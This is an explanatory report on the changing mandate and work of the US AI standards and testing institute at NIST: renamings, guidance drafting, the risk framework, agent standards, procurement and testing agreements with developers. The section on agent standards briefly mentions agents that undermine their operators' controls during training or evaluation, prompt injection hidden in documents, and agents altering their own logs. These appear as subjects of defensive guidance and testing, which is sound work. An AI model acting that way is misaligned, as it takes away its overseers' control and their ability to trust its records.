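# National AI standards and testing institutes when government priorities change

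## What the institutes are and how the American mandate changed

A national AI standards and testing institute is a small government office of scientists and engineers that writes voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence and tests advanced AI models. Most of the testing is on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time, and some of it happens before the developer releases the model. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in the autumn of 2023. By May 2024, Japan, Canada and Singapore also had institutes, and the European Union had an AI Office with scientific units.

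The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Its tasks have changed less than its name, and some changes that look like President Trump's began under President Biden.

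### Standards, evaluations and regulations

A *standard* is a published specification or practice, such as an agreed way of measuring an error rate or a list of steps for managing a risk. A voluntary standard is binding only if a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its protections work. For example, testers might give a model a series of hacking exercises and record how many it completes. A *regulation* is a rule with the force of law, and a company that breaks it can be fined or lose the right to sell its product.

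In American car safety, one agency handles both testing and regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data, shares them with the public and then sets national standards, as ABC News recounted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). These standards are regulations that carmakers must meet. The AI center can run tests and publish the data, but it cannot impose requirements.

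A voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice, usually because someone other than its author requires it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". A purchasing officer needs a way to test for such bias and will probably use a published test, which then becomes mandatory for any company that wants the contract.

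A government might want an office that can measure and advise but not command partly because a legislature cannot sensibly cap a capability that nobody knows how to measure. In May 2024 the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed a lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems the institute had to solve. A company also has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to testers who cannot fine it, and officials with no rule to enforce can revise their guidance as quickly as the models change.

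Developers share their models voluntarily and can refuse to do so. A worrying test result changes nothing unless the developer or another part of the government decides to act on it.

### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST, founded in 1901, is primarily a measurement laboratory. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, keeps official time and maintains the national database of software vulnerabilities. It does not license AI products or punish the companies that make them. Its best-known AI publication is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system. NIST (2024) described the framework to its advisory committee as a "voluntary resource" for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use such systems.

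The center is only one part of NIST's AI work. In October 2024, NIST's director described the institute as one of three "pillars", alongside an AI Innovation Lab and the use of AI in NIST's own measurement science and services (Locascio, 2024, *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory also works on AI standards, so the center's announcements cover only some of what the agency does.

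The Biden administration did not ask NIST to enforce the duties it imposed on AI developers. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* promised a combination of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures" and divided the work among several bureaus. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, was given the reporting requirements, and NIST was given the voluntary measures.

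Congress has authorised NIST's AI standards work in statute, but the center exists by executive decision. Its founding and 2025 mandates are press releases, and its current mandate is a page on NIST's website. Two administrations could therefore redefine the center without a vote in Congress, and a third could do the same.

### The founding around Bletchley

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute as governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first international AI Safety Summit. The department promised that the institute would work with Britain's own AI Safety Institute, which the British government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

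The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute a broad mandate. It would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places for researchers to study emerging risks and "address known impacts". The law firm Akin's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination and enabling privacy-preserving AI among the institute's tasks.

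A consortium of companies, universities and other organisations followed in February 2024 to advise on measurement. In May, as a second summit opened in Seoul, Raimondo published the institute's strategy and announced a network that would link it with its counterparts abroad. The strategy was based on the idea that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Raimondo said that "safety fosters innovation", and Biden's officials did not see a trade-off between the two.

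On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which accounts of the institute's later renaming tend to omit. It gave the institute, founded a year earlier with a broad social mandate, a national-security role as well. According to the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum formally made the institute American industry's "primary port of contact" in the government and strengthened its links with the intelligence community and the Departments of Defense and Energy. It also directed the institute to set up voluntary, unclassified safety testing of frontier models before their release, as the law firm Covington (2024) explained.

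### Revocation and renaming in 2025

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term (Counsel Stack, notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

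After the order was revoked, the institute remained part of NIST and still had staff and agreements, but it had lost the presidential policy that gave it a purpose. The government left it out of an AI summit in Paris that February. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename the institute but keep the word "safety", and a draft press release in which it kept largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement.

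That name was dropped within days, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He gave his reasons in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used for far too long "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

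The complaint is an odd description of the institute, which had no power to regulate and whose standards anyone could ignore. It makes more sense as a concern about where the guidance could lead. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and voluntary guidance can be the first draft of a binding rule. But Lutnick kept the office that writes the guidance, and in his statement he gave it six tasks, most of them familiar.

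### The two mandates compared

The table sets the Commerce Department's announcement of November 2023 beside its statement of June 2025.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models; provide test environments for researchers | Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security; make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
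| Standards | Facilitate standards for safety, security and testing | Develop guidelines on security; help industry write voluntary standards |
| Risks in view | Emerging risks and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Foreign AI systems | No task | Assess their capabilities, spread, security flaws and possible back doors |
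| Partners at home | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry, as its main contact in government; defence, energy, homeland-security and intelligence agencies |
| Work abroad | Align work with institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of international standards |
| Home | NIST | NIST |

The new mandate no longer covers discrimination, privacy or content authentication, and it no longer includes civil society as a partner. The word "safety" appears nowhere in the six tasks. Some of this work moved elsewhere in NIST. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST, though not the center, to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline. The consortium dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026, which NIST explained by the group's "newly expanded goals", according to The National (2026). Its six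 new task groups still included one on risks and impacts and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the groups but also notes that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or results, so a topic's presence on the list is weak evidence that anybody is working on it.

Biden's memorandum of October 2024 added two things that were not in the 2023 text: the role of industry's contact point, and ties to defence and intelligence agencies. It also made the testing voluntary and unclassified. Lutnick added the foreign part of the mandate in 2025. The center now had to assess adversaries' AI systems, monitor the state of international competition, and represent American interests against foreign rules. The 2023 announcement had described other governments as partners with whom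 the institute would "align and coordinate work", whereas the 2025 mandate presented them as rivals or as regulators to resist.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written as the news broke, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. That reading holds up well for the testing of American frontier models, since a company with a testing agreement in 2024 would have recognised the job described in 2025. But the job was no longer recognisable to researchers on algorithmic discrimination or officials at allied institutes.

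### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after the renaming the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. The plain-text version of the plan in an archive of AI policy documents, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), shows some sixteen different actions that involve CAISI by name. In most of them the center helps another agency or shares the lead. The ones it leads alone are all evaluations:

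- testing frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies expert in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- assessing adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, back doors and "malign foreign influence", especially in critical infrastructure;
- studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publishing the results where appropriate.

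The plan gives a reason for testing American frontier models: because the United States leads in AI, the risks in those models are probably "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. On this argument, the center's tests provide early warning of foreign threats. The argument does not depend on distrust of American companies, since a dangerous result is useful intelligence even if the developer never misuses its model.

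Many of the remaining tasks serve the government itself. NIST and the center were to publish guidelines for agencies to run their own evaluations, and the center was to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. The center would also help draft security standards for high-security data centers, include AI in the procedures for cyber incident response, advise on an intelligence-community standard for AI assurance, and help developers protect their models from theft and hostile insiders. It was to join a research programme on interpretability, which tries to explain why a model produces a given output. NIST was also to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

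The plan gave a small office a long list of tasks and specified no funding for any of them. Work on the evaluations followed. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

The plan also widened the stated range of risks again. Lutnick had told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, but the plan's introduction commits the government to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks" too. This gives evaluators support for studying dangers that no model has yet displayed, although a superior could still cite the press release to stop such a study.

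### Competitiveness and national security

The new direction is usually called "competitiveness", but none of these documents defines the term. The policy sentence of Executive Order 14179, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, commits the United States to AI "dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The Action Plan repeats these three goals. Competitiveness and security are therefore separate goals, and readers have to infer what each means from the actions listed under it.

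Competitiveness here means that American companies lead in building and selling AI and the rest of the world adopts their chips, models and standards. The White House wanted American AI to be the "gold standard" worldwide, and reasoned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The policy relies on light regulation at home, exports to allies, and opposition to restrictive rules abroad. National security means protection from deliberate harm such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, back doors in foreign software, and the theft of American technology. Both ideas were also part of Biden's policy. His 2024 memorandum ordered an assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage, but he assigned it to the National Economic Council rather than the institute.

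Security and competitiveness often call for the same work. An evaluation that finds a security flaw in a Chinese model both protects American users and helps American sellers. The two goals can conflict over American models. Suppose the center finds, shortly before a launch, that a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Delaying the launch, and perhaps keeping the details secret, would serve security, while shipping before a rival does would serve competitiveness. The White House included both goals in the opening of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, its June 2026 order on reviewing models before release. It refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", then immediately acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

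The center's mandate contains the same tension, because the center is supposed to both look for faults in American models and promote American interests against foreign regulators. A foreign ministry that reads a favourable report from the center has some reason to wonder whether the center wrote it as a tester or as an advocate.

### From "AI" to "SI"

The latest name came from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's explanation that morning: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial". The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues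 order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* attributes the order partly to public hostility to AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

NIST retitled its general page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017) and last modified it on 30 September. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the center's new name on 12 October, when it reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials. The order required only a swap of terms, but the new name also puts "Innovation" ahead of "Standards".

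The mandate barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the Information Technology Laboratory. The scope is also the same, because the executive order applies "SI" to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives that definition as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have given it, so it includes spam filters. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a machine far more capable than any human being.

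The term "SI" may still cause trouble for a standards office, because international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes all refer to artificial intelligence. Mondaq warns of complications if federal language diverges from theirs. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI. Until Congress enacts one, the center will draft guidance about SI under statutes that authorise work on AI.

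## Writing standards and guidance for voluntary use

NIST cannot force anyone to follow its AI guidance, so the guidance only has an effect if engineers, lawyers and buyers find it useful enough to adopt. This is the main reason its staff publish unfinished drafts, collect objections and rewrite. The process can take a year and a half, or stop partway without an announcement.

### From a request for information to a final text

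NIST usually begins with a request for information, a list of questions that anyone may answer. Its staff sometimes write a short concept paper setting out the direction, then write a draft and open it to public comment for a month or two. They revise the draft and publish either another draft or the final version. NIST also holds workshops during this process.

Congress called for the AI Risk Management Framework in a 2020 statute. NIST then issued a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops, according to its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, by NIST's count, and NIST published the final text on 26 January 2023.

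NIST's guidance on misuse appears to have stopped at a second draft. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute published the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which advises developers of general-purpose models that could also help someone cause serious harm. Comments closed on 9 September. The institute released a second draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order five days after the second comment period opened, but the period ran to its scheduled end. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no final text, and its last entry is the close of comments in March 2025.

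The center, by then called CAISI, started again on a narrower subject. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the result. The center gave the public 60 days to comment on which practices were missing, which were already established, and when benchmarks are less useful than other kinds of test.

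Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on how reliably AI agents perform. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil-rights groups welcomed the work and asked NIST to expand it. Both groups published their letters. The center said it did not plan to publish the feedback it received, whereas NIST had put the comments on the risk framework online. Without the comments, outsiders cannot easily tell whose objections changed the text.

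NIST appears not to have issued a final version by late 2026, but in July Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of testing institutes, already referred readers to the draft for advice on evaluating agents. A NIST draft can be useful to evaluators and influential long before it is finished, though its text may still change, which makes it harder to cite.

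Institutes do finish some documents after a change of government. NIST published guidelines on attacks against AI systems in January 2024, under Biden, and finalised a revised edition in 2025, under Trump.

### Submission to an international body

To become an international standard, a NIST guideline has to pass through a standards body such as ISO/IEC, the joint system of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National delegations and industry experts negotiate there until they reach consensus. The process is rigorous and can be slow, and many AI experts never take part in it.

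NIST writes "zero drafts", nearly complete texts that it offers to standards bodies as starting points. It first proposes topics and asks the public which to prioritize. It then publishes a concept paper, writes and revises a draft, and submits the result to a standards body, which it expects to make further changes.

The project was under way by March 2025, and the first full draft, on the public documentation of models and datasets, came out in July 2026 with comments open until 16 September. The accelerated route therefore took more than a year to produce a text that no standards body had yet begun to negotiate. The second topic, a general framework for testing, had reached only an outline. NIST left two other topics for a possible later round. One of them, labelling and detecting AI-generated content, had also disappeared from the center's mandate, though NIST says it chose topics based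 on public input and to avoid overlap with existing projects.

### The AI Risk Management Framework in use

NIST divided the framework into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while the other three can apply to individual systems.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, with a nurse approving each reply.

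- **Govern.** The hospital names a person who answers for the system and can switch it off. It decides that no draft goes out unread, and it writes into the vendor's contract that the model may not change without notice.
- **Map.** Staff write down who will use the system, on which patients, and what could go wrong. The model might miss a description of a heart attack or invent a dose. It might do worse with messages in Spanish. Nurses in a hurry might approve anything.
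- **Measure.** The hospital runs the model on several hundred old messages, and clinicians count the dangerous errors in each language. They also plant errors in some drafts to find out how many the nurses catch.
- **Manage.** Managers act on the figures. They might route any message that mentions chest pain straight to a person, limit the tool to English for now, or abandon the project. They repeat the measurements after launch.

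NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for every sector and use, so it does not specify how many dangerous errors are too many, and a hospital has to set its own limits. The framework helps an organisation ask questions, but following it is weak evidence that the answers were adequate, because a hospital could carry out all four of the framework's functions and still deploy a bad system.

NIST's framework also describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful biases managed. Of these qualities, fairness is the one the new administration's priorities addressed.

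### The revision ordered in 2025

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan ordered the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but it did not change the four functions.

How much NIST would remove depends on how it reads the instruction. The framework's executive summary contains none of the three terms, but it does mention harm to "the environment, and the planet" and warns that AI can amplify "inequitable" outcomes. An editor who took the order literally might delete a few phrases elsewhere, while one who followed its evident intent might drop fairness from the list of qualities. Deleting a few phrases would leave the hospital's comparison between languages in place. Dropping fairness would remove the text that a worried clinician could cite to support the comparison, although a model that does worse in Spanish is also less reliable.

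NIST has been slow to finish the revision. In a March 2026 progress report to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as still to come. In August, thirteen months after the order, NIST said on its website that a revised version was in progress. Meanwhile, the 2023 text remained available and NIST kept building on it, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

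### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 the center launched a programme for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using tools such as email, calendars and code. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* raises the concern that companies will not buy agents if they cannot trust them, or if one company's agents cannot work with another's systems.

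NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three "pillars". The first is industry-led standards, for which NIST hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and works to keep American influence in international bodies. The second is community-led protocols, the shared rules that agents and other software use to exchange messages. NIST looks for obstacles to compatibility, while the National Science Foundation invests in open-source projects. The third is research on how to test an agent's security and establish its identity.

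When an AI agent sends a request to a company's database, the company needs to know which agent it is, whom it is working for and what it may do. If the agent uses an employee's password, the log will show only the employee. NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses, according to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026).

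*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October and set out ten design principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not yet meet every principle. The detailed practice guide, with worked designs that a company could copy, was still to come.

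The center's separate request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions. In March NIST listed guidelines on that subject as upcoming. In October the center issued related guidance on incidents, written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It contains ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents, during training or evaluation, act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. The practices range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November a NIST bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced a report on a workshop of more than 400 people. Its next steps include updating NIST's general guide to handling cyber incidents,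 and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also lists planned guidance for incidents that involve autonomous agents.

That is a respectable output for nine months, but it consists of principles, practices and plans. In his summer keynote, Schlenoff, who heads a NIST division for AI research and standards, said that no consensus standards yet existed for agents. A buyer in late 2026 could ask a vendor whether its agents followed the ten identity principles, but not for a certificate of conformity to an agent standard.

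### How voluntary guidance gains force

Purchasing is the quickest way to put voluntary guidance into practice. On 18 March 2026 the center and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, announced a memorandum of understanding to support USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and compare AI models. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), the center is to contribute ways of measuring performance in real working conditions, guidelines for assessments before deployment, and tools for checking a system afterwards.

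The memorandum does not bind vendors, but if agencies use the center's benchmarks to choose models, a company that scores badly loses sales. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the two agencies also planned checklists for other agencies to adopt. Those checklists would spread the same tests more widely. FedScoop could not establish whether the evaluations would test for the "ideological biases" that Trump had ordered out of government AI, or whether anyone would publish the results.

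Contracts are the second route. GSA published drafts of a contract clause in March and June 2026 and issued the clause on 28 September. It took effect on 19 October and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must pass certain duties down to subcontractors that handle such data while carrying out activities described in an appendix to the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST wrote that appendix to describe who does what in the life of an AI system, and it now helps determine which companies a federal contract reaches. Contractors will need new terms with their own suppliers, so the wording will appear in contracts with firms that have never dealt with GSA.

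GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it remains policy only until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. NIST is also revising the framework that the clause refers to. A change to the appendix could alter a contractor's duties unless the contract specifies which edition applies.

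State legislatures provide a third route by citing NIST in statutes. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative-AI version of the framework, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's legislators wrote a similar defence around the framework itself into their AI Act of 2024. Neither state ordered companies to follow NIST, but a company that does so has something to show the attorney general. Both legislatures referred to the latest version of the NIST text, so federal officials who edit it can change what earns protection in Austin or Denver without a vote in either place. (California's frontier-AI law asks less of the standards themselves. Large developers must describe how they use them.)

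Courts are the slowest and least certain route. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable company would have taken, and the plaintiff's lawyer can readily cite a published federal guideline as evidence of what that care involves. Whether the company followed the guideline does not by itself decide the case. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggested that even a preliminary NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. This is only a warning from lawyers, but cautious companies plan around such warnings, and the draft already has some force once a general counsel tells engineers to follow it.

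### Whether standards outlast testing

People who advise these institutes sometimes argue that standards work survives a change of government better than safety testing because it is duller and business likes it. Business certainly does like it. Schlenoff's keynote collected praise for NIST from companies' 2025 submissions to the White House. IBM wanted American diplomats to keep using NIST's risk framework to influence allied governments, and PepsiCo credited the framework with spreading "innovation-friendly" policies. Abolishing it would therefore have annoyed the administration's own supporters.

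But in the United States, testing fared at least as well as standards. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Over the same period, the misuse guidance was not finalized and the risk framework remained under an order to delete parts of it.

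Whether work continued seems to have depended more on its subject than on its type. Guidance on attacks against AI systems, on benchmarks and on agent security continued, as did tests for cyber and biological risks, while work on discrimination and misinformation declined. The misuse guidance is harder to explain this way, because its subject, people using models to cause serious harm, is close to the center's current mandate. Its association with the revoked order may have hurt it, or the staff may have had other work. NIST has given no public reason that would settle the question.

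One advantage of standards is that a company, state or purchasing office that has adopted a published text can keep using it even if the office that wrote it closes. A testing programme needs new access, staff and computing time for every model. Until a standard is published, however, it is easier to cancel than a test, because a developer waiting for test results will notice if they never arrive, while hardly anyone is waiting for the second revision of a draft.

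### Whether industry-led standards favour incumbents

Large companies can afford to pay people to read drafts, attend workshops and sit on committees for years. They can press for rules that match what they already do, and a small competitor then has to copy their procedures or explain why it has not. A standard can also be too weak, because the companies it would inconvenience helped to write it.

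There is evidence that industry has influenced NIST's guidance. The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group that promotes open AI, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft on misuse. NIST also took feedback on the October incident practices from a task group of its consortium. According to MeriTalk, the group's intended participants are organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, which are the same organisations that would have the incidents. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards for agents, and the February initiative adopted almost the same phrase.

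The GSA clause is the best documented case because so many of the objections are public. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the June draft. GSA then narrowed the clause, mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", and tied subcontractors' duties to the handling of government data, much as Nvidia had asked. It had already removed an outright ban on foreign AI components after criticism of the March version (*GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, Mondaq, 2026).

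Not all of these changes helped incumbents at others' expense. A small contractor that uses a chatbot in its back office gained as much from the narrower scope as Microsoft did, and probably more, since it has fewer lawyers. GSA's new definition of information that reveals how the government works resembles a proposal from law professor Jessica Tillipman. For fully open models, GSA also waived the duty to pass on its foreign-control requirements, but it refused to do so for models whose makers publish only the weights, which must have displeased some large developers. Some of the companies' objections were also right, since a vendor cannot design for "unbiased" if nobody has defined it.

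The objection is a strong warning about who takes part, but a weaker argument that whatever industry asks for must be bad for everyone else. An institute can reduce the problem at low cost by publishing the comments it receives, explaining which ones it accepted, and paying for small firms and public-interest groups to take part. NIST has said that submissions on its zero drafts will become part of the public record. The center's refusal to plan the same for its benchmark guidance is hard to justify, because that guidance is about reporting evidence openly.

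### Recognising a standard that is too vague to test

The simplest check of a standard is whether two competent testers, working independently, could reasonably use it to reach opposite verdicts on the same AI system. If they could, the standard is too vague to test against.

The GSA clause contains some requirements that a tester can check and some that a tester cannot. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate and objective, and must provide "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, a phrase that MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* quotes. A court can decide after a dispute what was reasonable, but a tester cannot measure it beforehand. The contractor must also report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and a system that works in intermediate steps must make a summary of its recorded steps available to the user.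 A tester can check the date on the report and look for the summary.

NIST's identity principles also vary in how easily they can be tested. An engineer can test whether an agent can alter its own log by giving it the chance to do so. Testing whether its access is "minimal" is harder, because someone first has to decide what the agent needs for its job.

Vague requirements are usually missing details that a tester needs. A tester could not check "The agent shall resist malicious instructions hidden in documents" without knowing which agent settings to use, which attacks to try, how many times to try them, and how many failures are acceptable. A usable version might require that an agent with access to email obey no more than two of 200 attacks from a named collection, and that the tester keep the logs. People can then argue about whether two is too many. The number might also become outdated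 within months as attackers improve, so there is good reason to put it in a test procedure that staff can update and keep the broader aim in the standard.

Vague wording is sometimes deliberate. NIST kept the risk framework general so that a bank and a hospital could both use it, and negotiators sometimes choose "appropriate" because they cannot agree on a figure. Such wording causes problems when a buyer or a legislator treats the text as a test that a company can pass. A vendor that advertises itself as "compliant" with the framework has told its customer very little, and the customer should ask for what the hospital in the earlier example would have: the list of risks, the error counts, and the decision somebody made after reading them.

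## Drafting a testing agreement with a developer

Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so an institute that wants to test one has to negotiate a testing agreement, which sets the terms of access, confidentiality and feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

None of the five agreements is public. Outsiders have only NIST's press releases, a slide that its staff showed an advisory committee in March 2026, and remarks by the companies. These sources show that the center gets access to models before and after release, that it often receives models with weakened safeguards, and that it can test in classified settings. They do not reveal how much notice a developer must give, how long an agreement lasts, which models it covers, or who may publish what.

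Lawsuits may eventually reveal more. The Intercept (2026) used one to obtain more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But those contracts pay for prototypes of military AI tools and are unrelated to the center's tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House has also withheld the separate review framework it finished in August 2026. The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records about the framework on 7 August. By 1 September none had produced any, according to its counsel's *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026).

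### The legal instrument

An American institute can sign either a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which records what both sides intend to do, or a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside partners. The statute governing CRADAs sets rules on inventions and lets a laboratory keep commercially valuable results secret for up to five years.

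The center uses MOUs with developers and CRADAs with most other partners. On the March slide, NIST listed the benefits of the MOUs as privileged access to models, a confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the developers' terms of service. For the CRADAs, with groups such as the non-profit evaluator METR and the research institute RAND, it listed private benchmarks and data on how AI is spreading. NIST also counted three MOUs with frontier developers when it had announced only two, so an institute can evidently have a testing agreement that the public doesn't know about.

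An MOU is quick to sign and easy to amend, but usually neither side can enforce it. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) from DSIT, the department that runs UK AISI, is expressly voluntary and not legally binding, but it allows for separate binding agreements. The best arrangement is probably a loose memorandum for cooperation and a short contract for secrecy and security, where a breach would do lasting damage. Nobody outside the parties knows whether any clause of the American MOUs is binding.

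### Which models

The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to "major new models", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST has never publicly explained what makes a model "major".

If the developer decides which models are tested, the agreement is easy to sign, but an update that the developer considers minor may go untested even though it has added a dangerous skill. A numerical threshold, such as one based on the computing power used in training, is harder to dispute but goes out of date quickly. A third option is for the developer to notify the institute of every new model and let the institute choose which to test. This takes the developer little effort and suits a small office that could not test everything anyway.

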